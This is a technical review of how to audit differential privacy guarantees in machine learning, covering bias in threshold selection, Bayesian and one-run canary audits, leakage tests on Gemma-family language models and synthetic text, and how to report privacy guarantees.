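Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured this bias on simulated algorithms whose true privacy budget they knew. They ran 10,000 audits in each of twelve settings, using Clopper-Pearson intervals and keeping the best threshold. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true budget in at most 5% of audits. The bound met this standard with 100 samples each for members and non-members. With 1,000 each, it exceeded the true budget in 8% to 9% of audits in three of the four settings, and with 10,000 each, the rate reached 19.4%.

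They list the Bayesian method among the audits that appear to lack a correction, but they did not test credible intervals. The ICML experiments had about 512 samples on each side, a size between those where the simulated bias was absent and those where it was clear. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary, which offsets some of the bias. The Bayesian method is designed to remove that extra width, so the bias may affect it more.

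The remedy is to choose the threshold and compute the bound on different data. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest splitting the scores into five parts, choosing a threshold on one part and computing the bound on the other four. The auditor repeats this for each part and reports the largest bound, using a stricter confidence level to allow for the five attempts. For the ICML method, the auditor could use the shadow models to choose the threshold without extra training.

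Corrections of this kind lowered the bounds from earlier audits by 5% to 93%, though part of the drop occurs because the corrected methods are conservative. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's black-box audits, quoted earlier, also kept the best threshold. In a rerun of one of their experiments, the bound fell from 9.14 to 8.06 at a proven ε of 10, and from 0.63 to 0.16 at a proven ε of 1.

### Estimating how strong the attack is

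Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks*, object that the Bayesian method treats the attack used as the strongest possible one. If the algorithm's ε is at most some value, every attack must fall inside the region for that value. But a weak attack can fall inside the region for ε = 1 when a stronger one would not, so the probability that one attack falls inside the region can only overstate the probability that the algorithm is that private. This objection does not affect the lower end of the interval, but the upper end may be far too low.

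They add an unknown attack strength s, between 0 and 1. An attack of strength s has error rates between the edges of the regions for (sε, sδ) and (ε, δ). At s = 1 the two edges meet, and the attack is as good as the guarantee allows. The method takes error counts from several records or attacks and estimates s and ε together by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many pairs of values from their joint distribution. In a test with both error rates at 40%, the intervals were as narrow as those of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues only when s was at least 0.9.

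Yıldırım and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, using 20 randomly chosen records. Instead of training with DP-SGD, they added noise to the trained weights. Without that noise, and with random initial weights, the 90% interval for ε was 4.95 to 10.00. Noise with standard deviation 0.05 lowered the interval to 2.80 to 7.68, and noise with standard deviation 0.1 lowered it to 1.00 to 2.12.

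The extra parameter makes the estimate more cautious, but it can't reveal an attack that nobody tried, because the data show only how the tried attacks differ from one another. If all of them are weak in the same way, their error rates cluster, and the model will tend to fit the cluster as the result of strong attacks on a very private algorithm.

The ICML paper claims less than the objection assumes. It describes its result as the budget spent "w.r.t. a given class of attacks", and says that the upper end of the interval does not limit more powerful adversaries. Read that way, the interval for CIFAR-10 applies to LiRA, and assuming s = 1 is harmless. The objection applies to anyone who shortens "1.1 to 5.0 against this attack" to "ε is at most 5".

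### Many samples from one model

Even 500 training runs are too many for a large model. In the preprint, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried to reduce the number by inserting m test records into each model's training data and attacking them one at a time, so that 1,000 samples would need only 1,000/m models. To check this, they trained 6,666 models, which took about 10,000 GPU hours. They reported that for differentially private training, the method reduced the number of training runs by up to two orders of magnitude and still gave faithful estimates.

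The error counts give weaker support for the shortcut of using several samples per model. For vulnerable CIFAR-10 records at ε = 10, the estimates for m = 1, 10 and 100 samples per model agreed closely, but the attack had classified virtually every record as a member in all three cases, so each estimate mostly reflected the prior. Where the attack did work, the shortcut could fail badly. On vulnerable CIFAR-10 records without differential privacy, one sample per model gave an interval of 3.3 to 5.2, while ten per model gave 0.015 to 0.36.

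The ICML version dropped the claim. It reports "mixed results" and states that the team could not identify when the shortcut behaves consistently, leaving this to future work. Another obstacle is that Clopper-Pearson intervals and the Beta posterior both assume independent trials, but guesses about records in the same model are not independent because they share that model's randomness.

In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski introduced an audit that needs only one training run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, which are test records made for the audit, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest,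 and abstains on the rest.

If training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), however strongly the guesses depend on one another. For example, an auditor who makes 100 guesses and gets 85 right can rule out every ε below about 1.25 at 95% confidence.

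When δ is above zero, the theorem adds a penalty that grows with δ times the number of canaries. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), Xiang, Wang and colleagues simulated the 2023 audit and found that it gave no useful bound at δ = 0.01 with more than 100 canaries. For their own method, they prove that dependent guesses can do no better than guesses about separate, independent outputs with the same level of privacy. The method also accounts for the auditor keeping only the most confident guesses, which should be right more often than average. With enough canaries, the resulting bound came close to the true ε for simple algorithms that add Gaussian noise. The method tests a whole curve of FPR and FNR pairs, so its ε depends on the auditor having assumed the right curve.

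Audits of real networks give weaker lower bounds on ε. Dorseuil and colleagues reran the 2023 audit on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and an auditor who could observe training. At a proven ε of 8, the published method of choosing the number of guesses gave a bound of 3.57, but that method is invalid, and a valid one gave about 3.1. In a later version of the audit by Mahloujifar and colleagues, the auditor guesses which of two canaries was used in training. With the same correction, its bound fell from 5.18 to 4.39.

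Such results certify a lower bound on ε from one run, at a stated confidence level, but no upper bound. Because the count pools all the canaries, one very exposed record barely changes it. Bounds are weaker when the auditor can only query the final model. Boglioni and colleagues adjusted the pixels of their canaries to make them easier to detect, which more than doubled the black-box bound in some settings. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, obtain tighter bounds for auditors with full access by using the strength of each canary's signal, which is lost in a yes-or-no guess.

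All these audits require a random choice, before training, of which canaries to include. Without it, members and non-members may differ in other ways, such as collection date, and an attack can use those differences to tell them apart even if the model leaks nothing. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a framework that doesn't need the random assignment, which would let auditors test models that are already trained.

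## Applying the two methods to language models

Neither paper tests a model that generates text. The nearest case is the RoBERTa sentiment classifier of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. In the preprint, the proven ε was 4 and the 90% credible interval ran from 0.22 to 7.0, which is too wide to show much about the leakage. Cherubin and colleagues used only small networks on tabular data.

The mathematics of both methods also applies to language models. DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise to them as it would when training any other network, and an auditor can count an attack's errors whatever the model produces. Deciding what to protect before applying either method is harder, because text has no fixed fields and one person's details can appear in many places.

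### What to protect, and from whom

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a language model on messages from its patients. If the clinic wants to hide who its patients are, the threat is membership inference. If the attacker already knows this, the secret may be one field, such as a diagnosis. Or the clinic may worry that the model will repeat a phone number or a whole sentence word for word.

The attribute bound suits the diagnosis if the list of possible diagnoses is short. The method has to compare the gradients for all possible values, so 20 diagnoses require 20 gradients and 190 pairwise comparisons per message. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, and a passage of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 has about 10⁵⁴. Testing a sample of them isn't enough, because the largest distance might come from an untested value. For a pixel, Cherubin and colleagues suggest testing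 only the darkest and brightest values, but free text has no obvious extremes.

The attribute bound also assumes that the attacker knows the rest of the message. If he doesn't, the model might reveal that a patient mentioned insulin, and a bound on the diagnosis field would not cover that leak.

For free text, the clinic has to fall back on the membership bound, which limits how well anyone can tell apart two training runs when the only difference is that one message has been replaced. The replacement can be the same message with a different phone number, so the bound covers any secret inside a single message.

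The guarantee is weaker for a patient who sent ten messages. Neither paper works out this case, but the reasoning behind the closed-form bound extends to it. Changing all ten messages can shift the gradients by ten times as much on average, so a σ that limits an attacker to 55% correct guesses about one message allows about 90% correct guesses about the patient. The clinic could multiply σ by ten, or it could treat each patient as one record by sampling patients instead of messages and clipping each patient's combined gradient. Even then, the guarantee would not cover what relatives wrote about the patient in their own messages.

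The clinic also has to decide what outsiders will see. The bound assumes an attacker who can observe training, which is realistic if the clinic exchanges training updates with other clinics. If it releases only the finished model, the bound probably overstates the privacy loss, and the last-iterate heuristic gives an unproven estimate of how much. If the clinic later retrains on many of the same messages and releases a second model, an attacker can compare the two models, so the clinic has to count the privacy budgets of both runs.

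### Setting the noise for one fine-tuning run

Suppose the clinic treats each message as a record and trains with p = 0.01 and T = 300, so that it uses each message three times on average. It wants an attacker who starts from a fair coin flip to be right at most 55% of the time, which is β* = 0.9. Here p√T ≈ 0.173, and dividing by √2·erf⁻¹(0.1) ≈ 0.126 gives σ ≈ 1.38. A limit of 51% needs five times as much noise:

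| | At most 55% correct | At most 51% correct |
|---|---|---|
| β* | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 1.38 | 6.9 |
| Approximate μ | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Approximate ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Members found at an FPR of 1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Models needed to detect any leak | about 270 | about 6,800 |

The parameter μ comes from Gaussian differential privacy, another way of stating the guarantee. Training is μ-Gaussian differentially private if determining from its result which of two adjacent datasets was used is at least as hard as determining whether a draw came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution shifted by μ. The closed-form bound replaces DP-SGD with such a pair of distributions, with μ = 2p√T/σ. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives the ε for μ = 0.25, and the other ε comes from the formula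 used there.

These values of ε are approximate, and the clinic still needs a privacy accountant to certify (ε, δ) for the run. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that approximating DP-SGD by its Gaussian limit can make ε look too small. The clinic also needs to check which adjacency rule the accountant uses. The table assumes that one record is replaced by another, and an accountant that assumes a record is added or removed could report an ε about half as large for the same run. The approximation affects the 55% limit less, since the central-limit estimate of the required σ is 1.41 instead of 1.38.

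The last row of the table shows how hard it would be to confirm the result by audit. If the clinic finds an attack that just reaches the 55% limit and tries it on n separately trained models, the standard error of the attack's measured accuracy is about 0.5/√n. By a normal approximation, a one-sided 95% lower bound on ε rises above zero once the measured accuracy exceeds 50% by 1.645 standard errors. That takes (1.645 × 0.5/0.05)² ≈ 270 models, and even then about half of such audits would fail by chance to show that ε is above zero.

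Most organisations could not do this for a large model. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* that fine-tuning Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 12B took four hours on 32 chips. Repeating that 270 times would take about 35,000 chip-hours, nearly twice what they used for all their experiments, and the clinic would learn only that ε is above zero.

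The stronger the protection, the more models an auditor needs to detect a leak. With a large model, the clinic should therefore rely on the accountant for the guarantee and use audits to look for big failures, such as a bug that leaves out the noise.

### Auditing a model with canaries

Mitchell and colleagues at Google got thousands of samples from one training run by inserting canaries. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on about 466,000 publicly released emails from the energy company Enron, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For each type of canary, they made 6,000 texts, put a random half into the training data and kept the other half out as non-members.

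They generated their canaries with the model itself, by asking Gemma to write plausible emails from an energy company around the year 2000. They used a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. At a temperature of 0.8, the results read like ordinary office email, while at 3 they are mostly a jumble of fragments in different languages. Making the canaries requires no private data, so auditors can read them and insert them repeatedly without exposing anyone.

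The attack scores each canary by how much fine-tuning raised its log-probability. For a given threshold, the auditors count k canaries above it among the n members or non-members, and estimate the rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). This is the mean of the posterior that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues get from the Jeffreys prior, though Mitchell and colleagues use only the mean and not the whole distribution. They convert the two rates into

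μ = |Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)|,

where TPR is 1 − FNR and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. They report the largest μ over all thresholds that leave at least 30 canaries on each side. With 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members, the smoothing caps μ at 7.17.

Without differential privacy, the 12-billion-parameter model reached that cap. The attack separated members from non-members perfectly when canaries were generated at a temperature of 2 and each appeared ten times. Random token strings gave a weaker signal unless they appeared 30 times, apparently because LoRA has too little capacity to memorise pure noise. When the attacker instead had to complete the last ten tokens of a canary from the first 50, canaries generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 leaked most.

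The μ of 7.17 describes ten copies of a text, so it isn't comparable with a guarantee for one record. It is also an estimate, not a certified lower bound, and picking the best threshold biases it upwards. The team's bootstrap intervals resample the canaries, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the team trained the model again. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* extends the Bayesian method from ε to μ, which would give a full credible interval, but that method also assumes independent trials.

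The tests with differential privacy used a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, with one copy of each canary and σ = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, which is roughly 1/350 of the noise in the clinic's example. The proven μ was about 13,000, or about 570 on the more realistic assumption that training used each record five times. Both values are so high that they guarantee practically no privacy. When the team trained the model until it was as accurate as one trained without differential privacy, only the generated canaries gave a μ above 1.35, the level the team treats as concerning. The other types, including real emails, random tokens and invented personal details, stayed below it.

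When they stopped training after about half as many steps, even this tiny amount of noise reduced the leakage markedly compared with clipping alone. Only canaries written at a temperature of 0.8 to 1.5 still exceeded μ = 1.35. So an auditor with the wrong canaries could have passed a model that had almost no proven protection. The experiment does not show how much a model with a meaningful guarantee leaks. The threshold of 1.35 is lenient, because it corresponds to an attacker who is right 75% of the time, whereas the clinic's limit of 55% corresponds to μ = 0.25.

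### When outsiders see only text

An organisation might keep the fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic text that the model generates. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such text reveals about the original data. Three of its five authors, Wutschitz, Zanella-Béguelin and Shruti Tople, also worked on both of Köpf's papers.

They found that canaries designed for auditing models work poorly for auditing synthetic text. The usual canary is a rare sequence with high perplexity, which means the model assigns it a very low probability. Such canaries are easier to detect in the model, but the model is less likely to write anything like them, so they leave less trace in the synthetic text. Their own canaries start with words from the private data and continue with a moderately improbable ending. One of their attacks looks for synthetic texts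 that resemble the canary. Another, which worked better, counts pairs of adjacent tokens in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate the canary's probability.

Mitchell and colleagues tried a more expensive attack. They generated 100,000 synthetic emails, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on them, and attacked the copy as if it were the original. A canary may shift the choice of words slightly across thousands of emails, and training can add up these traces. None of the models in this comparison used differential privacy. The table gives μ:

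| Canary | Token-pair attack, 10 copies | Fine-tuned copy, 10 copies | Fine-tuned copy, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 0.70 |
| Generated at temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 0.36 |
| Design of Meeus and colleagues | 0.27 | 2.04 | 0.39 |
| Real Enron emails | 0.23 | 1.45 | not tested |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | not tested |

With ten copies and a temperature of 2, the attack found 33% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Synthetic text can therefore leak a good deal, though less than the model that generated it. Meeus and colleagues' canary design gave the highest value under the token-pair attack, so the best canary depends on the attack. The comparison understates the strength of their original method, which generated several synthetic datasets to calibrate each score.

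Read literally, the published pseudocode for this audit also inserts the member canaries into the copy's training data, which would reveal which canaries are members. The written description mentions only synthetic data, and the low values with three copies suggest that the experiments followed the description.

Private data can also reach a model through its prompt. With in-context learning, a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Private versions split the examples into groups, query the model once per group and add noise when they combine the answers. *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2026) audits four such systems, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, and measures privacy with respect to replacing one example.

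They could measure privacy loss far more precisely than is possible with DP-SGD, because the noise is added only after the model has answered. For each audit, they ran the model at least 10,000 times without noise, then simulated hundreds of thousands of noisy outcomes from the stored answers. For a system that classifies news by noisy voting, auditing with an attacker who saw only the final output gave a lower bound on ε of 3.93 when the proven ε was 4, and 7.88 when it was 8.

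The audits also found two design errors. One voting system used a textbook formula for Gaussian noise that does not hold at large ε, and at a claimed ε of 16 the lower bound was 17.3. In another system, which averages numerical representations of the answers, the designers underestimated how far one example could move the average when there was only one group. At a claimed ε of 8, the lower bound was about 13 on a set of conversations. Both lower bounds exceed the claimed ε, which refutes the guarantees.

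### What to report

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2025, shows how much a privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained it from scratch with DP-SGD, using σ ≈ 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 steps. They report ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens.

A sequence does not correspond to a single document or person. The training software packs short documents into one sequence and splits long ones across several, and it can sample the same document up to seven times. Repeated sequences count separately under the guarantee, so for a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times, ε could reach 14, with a larger δ.

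The team trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from scratch, which protected the pretraining data too. If they had applied it only during fine-tuning, as the clinic does, the model could still have repeated anything it memorised earlier. They prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and never got back the next 50, even approximately, whereas every earlier and later Gemma model they tested repeated some. This test detects near-verbatim copying and would miss subtler signs that a passage was in the training data. Differential privacy also made the model much less accurate. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B. The team compares its overall performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

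If only ε = 2 is known, the general inequality allows an attacker to guess correctly whether a sequence was in the training data up to 88% of the time. If VaultGemma's error rates followed a Gaussian curve, the limit would be 57% or lower. Gaps like this are the main reason Gomez and colleagues want researchers to report μ.

They start from an accountant's full curve, which gives the lowest possible FNR at each FPR. They then find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve is a valid bound everywhere, and measure the difference between the two curves, which they call regret. If regret is below 0.01, μ overstates the attacker's greatest advantage by at most two percentage points. For an image classifier with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, they found μ = 1.57 and a regret of about 0.001. At an FPR of 10%, an attacker could find at most 61% of members. The limit calculated from ε and δ alone would have been 99.95%.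 Another table in the paper lists μ = 1.3 for what appears to be the same model, but the 61% matches 1.57.

Values of μ are also easier to compare. Researchers usually choose δ according to the size of the dataset, so values of ε from different projects are hard to rank. For the Gaussian mechanism, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31).

μ does not describe every algorithm well. Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb is that regret stays below 0.01 when σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. The clinic's run, with σ = 1.38 and 300 steps, meets neither condition, and VaultGemma's σ is far too low. A μ computed from the accountant's curve would still be a valid bound for such runs, but it might be loose. If the only proven guarantee for an algorithm is a single (ε, δ) pair, there may be no finite μ.

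People also have more experience with ε. Kulynych and Honkela looked for values of μ that give the same attack risk as familiar values of ε with δ = 0. For ε = 1, the matching μ ranged from 0.22 to 0.40, depending on how they measured attack success and at what error rate. They recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, or ε/3 where rare events don't matter. Under the cautious rule, the clinic's μ of 0.25 corresponds to ε = 1.25.

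The clinic would do best to report both μ, with its regret, and the accountant's ε and δ. It should also state the adjacency rule, σ, p and T, and explain that the protected unit is one message and that the guarantee excludes the pretraining data. If it runs a canary audit, it should publish the error counts and the number of copies of each canary, and label the resulting μ as a measurement so that readers don't mistake it for the proven μ.
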